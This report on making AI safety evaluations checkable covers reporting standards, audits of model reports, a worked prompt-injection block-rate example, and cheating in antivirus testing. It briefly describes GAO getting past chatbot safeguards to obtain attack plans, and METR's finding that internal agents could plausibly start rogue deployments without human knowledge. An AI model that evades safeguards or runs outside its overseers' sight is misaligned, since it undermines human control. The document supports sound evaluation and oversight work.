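A safety report is checkable if an outside reader can learn from it what the developer tested, what happened, and what result would have counted against the claim. Since 2025, researchers and government bodies have published several lists of what these reports should contain. The table combines the main items from those lists and adds false refusals, which matter most in tests of safeguards.

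| Item | What the report should state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The danger in question and the kind of attacker | A test about beginners says little about a well-funded team |
| System | The exact version, and which safeguards were on | Customers may get something different |
| Test set | Number of items, who wrote them, how testers chose them, one example | An example shows how hard and how relevant the test is |
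| Event counted | The rule for success, the grader, and how often it agrees with human experts | A lenient or faulty grader changes the result |
| Effort | Attempts per item, tools, time and computing budget | More effort usually finds more failures and more ability |
| Result | Counts, the average and the worst case | An average can hide a rare but serious failure |
| Uncertainty | An interval and the number of runs | Small differences may be chance |
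| Comparison | A baseline at the same settings, or human scores and the conditions people worked under | A score means little alone |
| Cost | False refusals at the same settings | A filter that blocks everything stops every attack |
| Threshold | What result would have changed the conclusion, and when the developer decided this | Otherwise any result can count as reassuring |
| Testers | Who they were, who paid them and what access they had | Testers with little access or independence find less |
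| Departures | Changes to the standard method, and discarded runs | Either can raise or lower the score |

Developers often leave out the threshold. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of one. In it, a developer tells the British and American government institutes before testing that it will raise a model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model beats the average expert on two or more tests. A statement like that would have answered Mowshowitz, who asked about Mythos 5.2 what higher number would have changed Anthropic's decision.

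McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to state how long their safety staff had to consider the results before release. Having only a few hours would suggest that the results had little influence on the decision to release.

### Five reporting proposals

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose, is the most detailed. They wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of a test, such as who ran it and on what terms. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary table for each model. The similarly named *Evaluation Cards*, by Avijit Ghosh, Anka Reuel and colleagues in the EvalEval Coalition, describes a website that automatically collects published results.

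The fifth, NIST AI 800-2, is a draft guide by CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, and there is no sign yet of a final version.

| Proposal | Tests covered | Required or recommended items | Scoring | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
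| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks | 28 criteria on the threat, test design, elicitation, results, baselines and interpretation | 1, 0.5 or 0 per criterion | No known adoption by a developer |
| Audit Cards | Any evaluation | Justifications, assumptions, limitations; testers, scope, method, access, integrity, review | 2, 1 or 0 per item | No known adoption by a developer |
| EvalCards | General-purpose models | Input types, languages, ability and safety results, outside risk assessments | None | Sample cards for three models, by the proposal's authors |
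| Evaluation Cards | Published benchmark results | 28 fields on the benchmark and the run | Share of fields filled in, with no grade or pass mark | Public site with results from 30 organisations |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | Nine practices on setting objectives, running tests and reporting | None; voluntary | Draft, already influential among government institutes |

The NIST draft has the most official weight. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (2026), it advises evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and not to generalise beyond what a benchmark measures. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says that the draft also suggests evaluators consider publishing results for each test item, and that it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. NIST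 (2026) said that the international network of government AI institutes had reached a preliminary consensus that reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including the draft. The network's guide, NAAIMES (2026), cites the draft.

However, that guide and the first version of STREAM both exclude red-teaming and other tests of safeguards, so the most detailed guidance does not cover the tests behind claims such as "blocks 95% of attacks". Audit Cards (Staufer et al.) covers these tests but refers readers elsewhere for the technical details that each kind of test requires.

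### What audits of real reports found

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives (one set is for human graders and another for AI graders), so at most 23 apply to any one test. Of those 23, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, including eight that were met fully by at least one. No report even partly met the other seven, which include providing an example question, full details of elicitation and a statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

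The reports scored lower on individual tests than these totals suggest. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another. The Opus 4 report's best result on any test was 11 of 23, and the Gemini report's was 5 of 19. All three reports predate STREAM, so these scores show how much was missing, not that anyone broke a rule. Reed and colleagues helped write the standard they applied, although they let the companies dispute their judgements.

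In two cases, the missing details would have changed what a reader concluded. In one, OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had hidden an improvement in a potentially dangerous ability, though OpenAI could not have known about a recommendation SecureBio had not yet published.

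In the other case, Google DeepMind reported six scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro without any human comparison. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from published research. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and roughly the same on the rest. The virology comparison favours the model because the experts had taken the harder version of the test.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025, some written by developers and some by outside testers, and the average was 0.86 out of 2. The reports did best on limitations (1.30), scope (1.25) and method (1.15), but scored only 0.35 on testers' access and resources and 0.15 on integrity, which covers how the developer chose and paid the testers. No report stated what change to the model would make its results outdated.

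*Evaluation Cards* has much broader coverage, with about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of some 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported a result, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and developers supplied none. The data come from leaderboards and structured databases, so they may omit settings that a developer mentions only in the text of a system card.

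Missing settings matter because different testers often get different scores. In 94 of the 181 groups of results that came from more than one organisation, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold.

Dhar and colleagues' sample cards show the same gaps for individual models. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese model, they found 11 capability results and a list of 63 languages, but no safety results. For a version of the open model OLMo 2, they found one safety score, 80.6, with no metric given.

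### Rewriting "blocks up to 99% of attacks"

Suppose a company called Acme announces that a new filter "blocks up to 99% of attacks" on its AI agent, which reads email. The test behind this invented claim had 600 attack scenarios, 100 in each of six categories. On the first attempt, the numbers of successful attacks in the six categories were 1, 3, 5, 7, 10 and 22, or 48 in total. The 99% is the result for the best category. A statement that a stranger could test would read:

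> Acme tested version 2.1 of its agent, with the filter that customers get, on 600 prompt injection scenarios from an outside firm. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out any planted instruction. On the first attempt, 48 attacks succeeded (8.0%; 95% interval 6.1% to 10.4%), compared with 150 (25%) on the same version without the filter. When the firm made ten attempts per scenario, at least one succeeded in 126 scenarios (21%). The worst category was calendar invitations, where 22 of 100 attacks succeeded on the first attempt. The agent refused 60 of 2,000 harmless requests (3.0%), compared with 20 (1.0%) without the filter. The firm did not adapt its attacks to the filter.

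This is too long for a headline, but "attacks succeed 8% of the time with the filter and 25% without it" is not.

The interval comes from a standard formula, the Wilson interval. For *k* successes in *n* independent trials, the 95% interval is

(*k* + 1.92) ÷ (*n* + 3.84) ± [1.96 ÷ (*n* + 3.84)] × √(*k*(*n* − *k*) ÷ *n* + 0.96)

The 1.96 is there because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. The other constants are its square (3.84), half of that (1.92) and a quarter of it (0.96). For Acme's filter, *k* is 48 and *n* is 600:

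- The centre is 49.92 ÷ 603.84, or 8.267%.
- The margin is (1.96 ÷ 603.84) × √(44.16 + 0.96), or 2.180 percentage points.
- The interval therefore runs from 6.1% to 10.4%.

The formula also reproduces an example in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED). A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

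The calculation assumes that the 600 scenarios are independent. If the firm had written 60 attacks and made ten slight variations of each, counting 60 trials would be safer, and the interval would widen to about 3% to 18%. A reader can make this correction only if Acme says how the firm wrote the scenarios. More elaborate methods can account for differences between test items. NIST tested one in its report AI 800-3, using results from 22 language models, and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

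Acme should also report the counts for all six categories. The best and worst results of six are both likely to be partly due to luck, and the full list lets readers see whether calendar invitations stand out. Here they do, with more than twice as many successes as the next category.

### Understanding a result and reproducing it

Acme's new statement lets a reader understand the result but not reproduce it. If an outsider wrote 600 new scenarios and 90 attacks succeeded, Acme could reply that the new attacks were harder to resist. To reproduce the original test, the outsider would need the original scenarios, the grader and its instructions, the model's settings, the simulated mailbox and access to version 2.1.

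Stanford HAI's *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024) argued that describing a test in words is often not enough, because small details can change the result. It recommended that developers also release code, data and the models they use as graders. At the time, only three of 14 major developers ran tests for intentional harm that outsiders could reproduce.

*Rollout Cards* (2026) proposes an archive for each test run. The archive would include the rule used to calculate each published number from the raw records, and a list of what that rule left out. In Acme's case, the archive would show whether the firm ran 600 scenarios or ran 700 and discarded 100 in which the agent crashed.

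A developer might publish all its code without explaining what the score means, or explain the score well and release nothing. *Evaluation Cards* therefore has separate measures for whether readers can understand a result and whether they can repeat the test. STREAM mainly helps readers understand results. McCaslin and colleagues accept that even a very detailed report may not let others repeat a test that uses a private model or private questions.

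Even an exact repeat of a test may give a different number, so an outsider who repeats Acme's test and finds 52 successes instead of 48 has confirmed the result. The Princeton researchers ran 14 models more than 500 times in total and found that an agent often produces different outcomes when it repeats a task under identical conditions. They therefore recommend several runs per task, and used five themselves.

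### Dangerous details and leaked questions

Publishing everything needed to reproduce a test could do harm. Successful jailbreaks and questions about weapons could help attackers, and later models may train on any test questions that are published. ISED recommends withholding all three from the public, but sharing some of this material with trusted bodies and with the developer, which has to fix the weaknesses.

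A developer can therefore release its evidence in layers:

| Layer | Contents | Who sees it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Counts, settings, baseline, intervals and a redacted example | Everyone | Readers can't judge the attacks themselves |
| Sealed annex | Attack prompts, dangerous questions, full elicitation methods and transcripts | Government institutes and other vetted testers | The public has to trust the people who read it |
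| Held-back test items | Questions that no developer has seen | An independent body that runs the test | Sending the questions to a developer's servers may reveal them |

Under STREAM, a developer loses no credit for omitting a hazardous detail from its report if it gives that detail to an independent party, such as a government institute, and the report includes a statement from that party. The statement should be in that party's own words, unlike Anthropic's paraphrase of CAISI's verdict on Fable 5.

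Held-back items also help show whether a model has trained on the public part of a test. If Acme's agent resisted 97% of the published attacks but only 85% of similar unpublished ones, it would most likely have learned the published ones. ISED warns that the unpublished share has to be large, because developers can use released questions to generate more training data like them. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*. It will begin with models that handle both images and text.

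Neither danger justifies withholding every question. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the test measured recall of facts or the ability to plan. Reed and colleagues point out that publishing one question, with the pathogen's name removed if necessary, would have shown which ability was tested and carried little risk.

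### What a checklist cannot do

A complete report can describe a poor test. If all 600 of Acme's attacks were old ones that the filter had been trained on, Acme could say so, fill in every item and still have learned almost nothing about how the filter handles new ones. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their standard even if its tests are "highly flawed", and warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. Under the Audit Cards scoring, a developer gets full marks for review if it admits that nobody reviewed its test and explains why.

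Forensic science has had a similar problem. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) compares a US standard for testing DNA-analysis software with five crime laboratory reports totaling more than 280 pages. Complying with the standard did not make the tests adequate.

A checklist also can't establish that the answers are true. Staufer and colleagues note that other industries rely on formal scrutiny and occasional legal action for that.

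Length is another problem, because a report can satisfy STREAM whether a bad result appears on page 1 or page 150. The summary of Anthropic's card for Mythos 5, for example, left out the sabotage result. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers have little time for evaluation reports and read them at a high level. A reporting standard could require the summary to include the worst category and the largest deterioration since the previous model.

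Additional reporting requirements may take time away from testing. *Evaluation Cards* collects its data automatically, partly because few developers have adopted earlier forms that they had to fill in by hand. McCaslin and colleagues reply that a few sentences are enough for many of their criteria, and that a clear template might even save time. ISED also supports templates, but warns that very rigid ones could encourage developers to game them.

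Even a perfect checklist would not reveal a test that the developer left out. Readers would need a public record of planned tests to notice the omission. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to such a record, but that field is empty for all 635 benchmarks on the site.

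## What went wrong in independent tests of security products

Unlike drug companies, makers of antivirus and other security software do not have to give a regulator their test plans and data, so buyers have relied on private laboratories to check how many attacks a product stops. These tests are the closest precedent for tests of AI safeguards, because companies in both fields advertise block rates against attackers who adapt. A laboratory typically runs malicious files (malware) against several products and counts how many each one stops. It also runs harmless files and counts the false alarms.

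### Qihoo 360's special configuration

On 30 April 2015, the testing laboratories AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin jointly revoked every award they had given that year to products from the Chinese company Qihoo 360. Qihoo's free antivirus software contained four engines, the components that recognise malware, including its own, QVM, and one from a rival vendor, Bitdefender. Every version Qihoo submitted for testing had the Bitdefender engine on and QVM off. As far as the laboratories could tell, customers in Qihoo's main markets got versions with QVM on and the Bitdefender engine off, which meant considerably weaker protection and probably more false alarms.

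Customers could switch on the Bitdefender engine themselves, but The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015) explained that most tests use default settings because most people never change them.

Qihoo denied any manipulation and said it had declared the configuration when it submitted the software, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. It also said that its public version used its own engine because most customers' devices had little computing power, and that the tests reflected Western habits rather than Chinese ones. The claim that it declared the configuration has some support. A forum thread, anon's *AV-Comparatives* (2015), quotes a note from the original version of that laboratory's March report, which said that Qihoo's English product used Bitdefender's engine without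 QVM and that the results did not apply to the company's other products. Readers who saw only the award would not have known this. The laboratories said that Qihoo confirmed the difference only after several requests.

A later test shows how much the choice of engine can matter. In October 2017, AV-TEST scored two versions of another Qihoo product under separate names. AV-TEST's *Qihoo 360 Total Security (Default Engine)* gives the default version 1 point out of 6 for protection, and the version with engines from Avira and Bitdefender 4 points. Both scored the same for speed and for usability, which covers false alarms.

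Testers who get the product the way a customer does can still be cheated. This precaution might not have exposed Qihoo, because some of its special versions were on seemingly public pages of its website. It would not have exposed Tencent, another Chinese vendor, which lost its 2015 awards soon afterwards. iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests* reports that AV-TEST became suspicious when Tencent's speed scores improved sharply from one month to the next. The software used file names to recognise the programs in AV-TEST's speed test, and did not scan them. AV-TEST confirmed this by renaming the programs, which should have made no difference but significantly reduced Tencent's performance. The same code was in all recent public versions, according to the laboratories' statement in Graham Cluley's *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests* (2015).

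### Cylance's broken samples

The American company Cylance sold antivirus software that used machine learning to judge whether a file was malicious, instead of matching it against known malware. The company argued that most independent tests favoured the older vendors and encouraged customers to run their own tests, sometimes with samples it supplied.

SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry* describes a dispute over one set of samples in April 2017. An engineer tried several products on 48 files supplied by Cylance. Cylance's product flagged all 48, and its competitors missed some. Ars Technica, which broke the story, reported that nine of the files looked suspect and only two of those contained malware. The engineer concluded that Cylance was trying to win the sale with files that only its own product would flag.

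A rival that flagged all 41 real threats and none of the seven harmless files would have made no mistakes but scored 85% (41 ÷ 48), while Cylance made seven mistakes and scored 100%. SecurityWeek put Cylance's false positive rate at just over 14.5%, but that figure (7 ÷ 48) is the share of Cylance's alarms that were false. A false positive rate is the share of harmless files that a product flags, which here was seven out of seven. Neither figure is much of a guide to everyday use, because the seven files were broken malware, which looks more like working malware than ordinary files do.

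Cylance (2017) admitted distributing broken samples, but "only by accident". It had been repacking known malware to change each file's digital fingerprint, so that products could not recognise the file by looking it up. The automatic repacking sometimes damaged files so that they no longer ran. Cylance said it now tested each sample before sharing it. The explanation is plausible, but it means Cylance had given potential customers samples without checking that they worked.

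Broken attacks would also inflate an AI safeguard's block rate, which Anthropic avoided by filtering the prompts in its first Constitutional Classifiers test.

Cylance's complaint about independent tests had some merit. If a laboratory tests antivirus products on files they have already identified as malware, the products will score close to 100% and may still miss new attacks. David Harley, a researcher and former senior fellow at the established vendor ESET, told SecurityWeek that testers used lists of known malware mainly for certification, not for comparing products. An anonymous tester said that he, and probably most laboratories, found new threats independently. The head of the testing company NSS Labs defended Cylance's approach and criticised only its execution.

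The other dispute was about the baseline. Sophos (2016), a competitor, said that Cylance had disabled default protections in Sophos's product for a demonstration in Las Vegas, and that Sophos won when a customer insisted on turning them back on. Sophos had an interest in saying so, though it reported similar complaints from other vendors. Newer vendors also used VirusTotal, a Google service that checks a file with more than 50 antivirus engines, to suggest that older products missed new threats. But SecurityWeek's *Inside The Competitive Testing Battlefield of Endpoint Security* notes that VirusTotal runs only part of each product, so the full product might have stopped the same file. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it compared its own model with classifiers to a rival's model without them.

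### NSS Labs and CrowdStrike

NSS Labs sold reports on competing security products and also tested products privately for their vendors. In April 2016 the security company CrowdStrike hired NSS to privately test its main product, Falcon. CrowdStrike considered the results inaccurate, and NSS tested Falcon again. While the two companies were discussing a third round, NSS said it would also test Falcon for a public report. NSS got a copy through another company, although CrowdStrike's terms barred customers from giving outsiders access and prohibited "any competitive analysis".

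CrowdStrike sued on 10 February 2017, four days before NSS was due to present the results at a major conference. In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*, the US District Court for the District of Delaware refused to block the report. The judge was not convinced that NSS had used confidential information from the private test. He also found no trade secrets in the report, because NSS had tested only how the software responded to attacks, not how it worked inside. He reasoned that CrowdStrike could publicly rebut any wrong results, and that buyers would learn from the exchange. He agreed that letting any vendor that questioned a test stop its publication would jeopardize NSS's business.

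NSS published its results on 14 February and gave Falcon a "caution" rating. ChannelWeb's *CrowdStrike and Malwarebytes slam NSS Labs AV report* says CrowdStrike responded that the test was incomplete and that NSS had run it with all of Falcon's prevention features disabled. NSS had conceded that the rating "may have been different had it completed the test", according to a mailing-list post from that week, *Crowdstrike fails NSS Advanced Endpoint Protection Group Test* (2017).

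The two companies settled in May 2019. SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike, NSS Labs settle legal disputes over product testing* reports that NSS then said its testing had been incomplete and Falcon had not been properly configured, and apologised for publishing inaccurate results. The terms were confidential, and a company may apologise partly to end a lawsuit. But if the statement is accurate, CrowdStrike's main complaint was right, and buyers had a misleading rating for more than two years. The judge had treated the public's limited interest in tests of old products as a reason not to delay the report, but it is an equally good reason to correct mistakes quickly.

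### The dispute over advance notice

NSS was also in a dispute over how much vendors should know before a test. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include most vendors and a smaller number of testers, adopted a testing standard in May 2018. The standard does not prescribe a test method. According to AMTSO's website, as quoted by SearchSecurity, a laboratory that follows the standard must publish a detailed test plan before testing so that vendors can point out problems.

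NSS refused to follow the standard. In September 2018 it filed an antitrust suit against AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, alleging that advance notice gave vendors "the ability to cheat". It also accused them of agreeing to boycott testers that did not comply.

In *NSS Labs, Inc. v. Symantec Corporation*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint in August 2019, but allowed NSS to revise it. The judge found it plausible, as AMTSO argued, that tests are fairer when testers and vendors communicate. The standard was voluntary, ESET had voted against it, and NSS had not shown that the vendors had power over the market. NSS dropped the case that December, so no court decided whether advance notice had helped anyone cheat.

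AMTSO's case was weaker on membership, where it conceded that vendors outnumbered testers. The US Department of Justice, in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), urged the court not to assume that AMTSO qualified for a legal protection that requires a standards body to balance competing interests. NSS later said AMTSO had become fairer, while an AMTSO board member called the lawsuit "disruptive, expensive, and without merit".

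NSS also became less willing to publish bad results. SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET* reports that in 2019 NSS removed the names of low-scoring vendors from its main report, a policy its chief executive called "promote, not demote". Readers could no longer tell a product that had done badly from one that NSS had not tested. This resembles publication bias in medicine, except that the tester was withholding the poor results.

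### Several winners in one MITRE evaluation

MITRE, an American non-profit, imitates the methods of known hacking groups and publishes what each security product detected or blocked. It does not rank the products, but TechSpective (2025) observes that nearly every well-known vendor still finds a way to claim victory.

After the 2025 evaluation, Sophos announced "100% detection" and Trend Micro (2025) announced 100% "analytic coverage". Cynet advertised 100% protection and 100% detection for the third round in a row on the page for its *1H 2026 Examination of Cyber Hostility and Operations*. Trend Micro listed its figure among outcomes "after configuration change", meaning it had adjusted its product's settings. A footnote on Sophos's results page also limits a claim to results after a configuration change. Sophos reported the highest possible rating on 25 of 28 sub-steps (89%), so its 100%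 presumably includes detections with lower ratings.

Palo Alto Networks used a stricter measure for the two previous evaluations, claiming 100% "technique-level" detection without delays or configuration changes. A buyer who saw only the percentages would think all these products had done equally well. An analyst at the research company Forrester told SecurityWeek that a vendor claiming 100% is probably selecting favourable parts of the results, using unrealistic settings or treating the evaluation as a contest. MITRE does not rank products, which avoids naming a misleading winner but lets each vendor pick its own measure.

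Vendors can also decline to be tested. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would not take part in that year's MITRE evaluations, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed on 12 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). Techzine counted 30 participants in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025.

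SentinelOne (2025) said it withdrew from MITRE's 2025 evaluation to prioritize its own products, and Palo Alto Networks gave a similar reason. Taking part requires a lot of work, so this may be the whole explanation. But MITRE had also changed the evaluation to put more weight on blocking attacks and on alert quality, and outsiders cannot know whether any vendor expected a worse result. Palo Alto Networks repeated its earlier 100% scores in its withdrawal announcement, so buyers could easily end up comparing one vendor's old score with another's new one.

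### Licence terms and payment

A vendor may be able to prevent a test through its licence instead of withdrawing from it. NSS alleged that several vendors prohibited comparative testing and barred customers from lending their copies to testers. The Delaware court did not decide whether CrowdStrike's clause was valid, but it cited the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids terms in standard-form contracts that stop a customer from assessing a product's performance.

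Such clauses can suppress comparisons even if nobody enforces them in court. Sophos said it removed a video comparing its product with Cylance's because Cylance had threatened the reseller that supplied the software. It also said that Cylance was breaching Sophos's licence by using Sophos's software in public demonstrations. If so, Cylance was showing comparisons that favoured it while suppressing one that did not. Vendors can also prevent a comparison by refusing to cooperate. Panda Security, an older vendor, told SecurityWeek that it had offered to pay for an independent comparison with newer products, but that none of their makers would take part.

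Panda's offer also raises the question of who should pay. A reseller of Cylance's software complained that laboratories design their tests to suit the established vendors that fund them. Laboratories have a commercial reason to keep vendors happy, and AV-TEST supplies vendors with certificates and logos for their publicity. Public money can reduce this dependence. The Austrian state partly funded AV-Comparatives' *Whole Product Dynamic "Real-World" Protection Test* (2015), a joint project with the University of Innsbruck.

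NSS had a more complicated conflict of interest because it publicly graded companies that also hired it for private tests. In its report on CrowdStrike's Falcon, NSS disclosed that it had included the product free of charge. Readers also needed to know that CrowdStrike had been a client and that the two companies had disagreed about the earlier results.

A test paid for by a vendor can still be accurate. Sophos asked the laboratory MRG Effitas to compare its product with Cylance's on very new malware, and reported that Sophos blocked 97% and Cylance 91%. Sophos did not say how many samples the laboratory used. If it used 100, the six-point gap could be due to chance. Sophos could also choose whether to publish the result, so readers would probably not have seen it if Cylance had won.

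### Five rules and their limits

Testers and vendors have never agreed on one complete code, but the disputes support five rules.

| Rule | Where it failed or remains contested | What it would mean for an AI safety figure |
|---|---|---|
| Get the product as a customer would | Tencent's public versions contained the trick; NSS misconfigured a copy it got without CrowdStrike's help | Testers use an ordinary account, confirm the settings and reword some attacks to see whether the score holds |
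| Publish the method beforehand | NSS argued that advance notice helps vendors cheat | The developer or tester announces the scoring rule, number of attempts and baseline, but keeps the attacks secret |
| Report false alarms beside detections | A count means little without the number of harmless files | Every block rate appears with the share of harmless requests refused at the same settings |
| Allow disputes but no veto | NSS took more than two years to correct its Falcon result; vendors can still refuse to take part | The developer can publish a reply and get a prompt retest, but cannot stop publication |
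| Disclose payment | A statement about one test can leave out the rest of the business relationship | The report names whoever paid and any other work the tester does for the developer |

AV-Comparatives was already reporting false alarms systematically in 2015. In its *File Detection Test March 2015* (2015), ESET and Baidu each detected 98.6% of 131,189 malware samples, but ESET raised one false alarm and Baidu raised 94. The laboratory gave some products lower awards because of their false alarms. It tolerated ten false alarms before penalising a score, according to its *Anti-Virus Comparative* (2015). However, the results list gives counts rather than rates, and 94 false alarms would be far more serious in 1,000 harmless files than in a million.

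Whether to give vendors advance notice is harder to settle, because both sides had good arguments. Tencent exploited what it knew about AV-TEST's tools, which supports NSS's fear of cheating. But if CrowdStrike had been able to check the set-up of NSS's public test, it could have pointed out that the prevention features were off. A tester can reduce both risks by letting the vendor confirm the configuration and comment on the scoring rules, while keeping the samples secret. Some risk of cheating would remain, because a vendor can learn even from a general plan which kinds of attack to prepare for.

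## Having outsiders repeat AI safety tests

Outsiders check AI safety claims mainly by reading the developer's evidence, testing the public product, testing with special access, or working inside the company.

| Kind of check | What it can confirm or refute | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the developer's evidence | Whether the arithmetic is right and the evidence supports the conclusion | Whether the evidence is accurate and complete |
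| Testing the public product | Whether an attack works on what customers get | What the model could do with its safeguards off, and how often it fails in real use |
| Testing with special access | What the model can do without safeguards, and how much each safeguard adds | Whether the developer has other versions or worse results |
| Working inside the company | Claims based on user traffic, staff surveys or unpublished tests | Whether staff are hiding something |

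OpenAI calculated its 65-80% reduction in undesired answers from ChatGPT traffic, so only someone with access to the company's records could check it. An ordinary account is enough, however, to refute a claim that a chatbot never helps anyone plan a bombing.

### What reviewers find by reading

The easiest check for outsiders is to read the developer's argument, and this does catch mistakes. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on an internal survey about how staff used them. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", presumably the reassuring answer. METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

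METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Readers who checked only whether METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed the criticism.

A reviewer also needs to see the right version of a report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

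METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The phrase "less than two" is a best-case figure because it would also be true of a speed-up of 1.1.

The private material also affected METR's verdict. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

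### GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four chatbots without their makers' help. It released the results on 18 November in its report *Artificial Intelligence*.

According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO talked with experts and then chose two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. It picked the four most popular platforms based on usage statistics and randomly assigned each one a scenario and a letter from A to D.

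All four platforms produced a plan that GAO judged feasible, each in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It said the platforms had combined existing information into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months.

Safeguards on all four platforms responded at some point, for instance by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but GAO got past them with common techniques. The same results would therefore support both a developer's claim that safeguards detected the misuse in all four cases and a claim by GAO that they failed in all four.

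The tests can't show which chatbot is safest. GAO identified the platforms only by letter in its results and tested each in just one scenario, so a difference between two platforms might come from the scenario. GAO's summary doesn't include the number of prompts or failed attempts, so readers can't calculate an attack success rate. Even four successes in four independent tries are consistent with a true success rate as low as 47%, because at that rate all four would succeed about 5% of the time (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05).

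It is also unclear how much the chatbots helped. A second team using only a search engine, like the control group in the laboratory trial with novices, would have given GAO a baseline for measuring the time saved.

The result shows that the leading chatbots do not reliably refuse to help plan an attack, but it does not contradict narrower claims. For example, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and GAO's scenarios involved none of these. One successful plan per platform is also not evidence of a universal jailbreak. Bot Mutiny reports that company officials generally responded that they would keep improving safety.

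### Special access for government institutes and METR

A tester who uses the public product can't tell whether an attack failed because the model refused, a classifier blocked it or the model lacked the ability. The tester needs a version with the safeguards off to distinguish these causes. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which surveys practice up to December 2025, found that most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users.

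The main exceptions were the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI. Both tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. In a few cases, developers also let government testers see internal documents or a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that private auditors should do most of the work under public supervision, because most governments will struggle to keep enough specialists and match the industry's pace. That may be right in general, but UK AISI, a government body, was among the most successful of Fable 5's early testers.

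Special access creates a secrecy problem because the developer wants to protect its model and the tester wants to keep its questions out of the training data. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried a possible solution with Anthropic and UK AISI. The test runs in a sealed area of a chip, where neither side can see the other's secrets. So far they have used it only on small systems not in commercial use.

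Before releasing the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, OpenAI let METR evaluate it and assess its risks (METR, 2025). OpenAI has also published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, though most developers keep such agreements confidential.

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic took part in a broader pilot in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them.

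METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. Tests of public products could not have supported that conclusion, because it concerns unreleased models and the companies' internal monitoring.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

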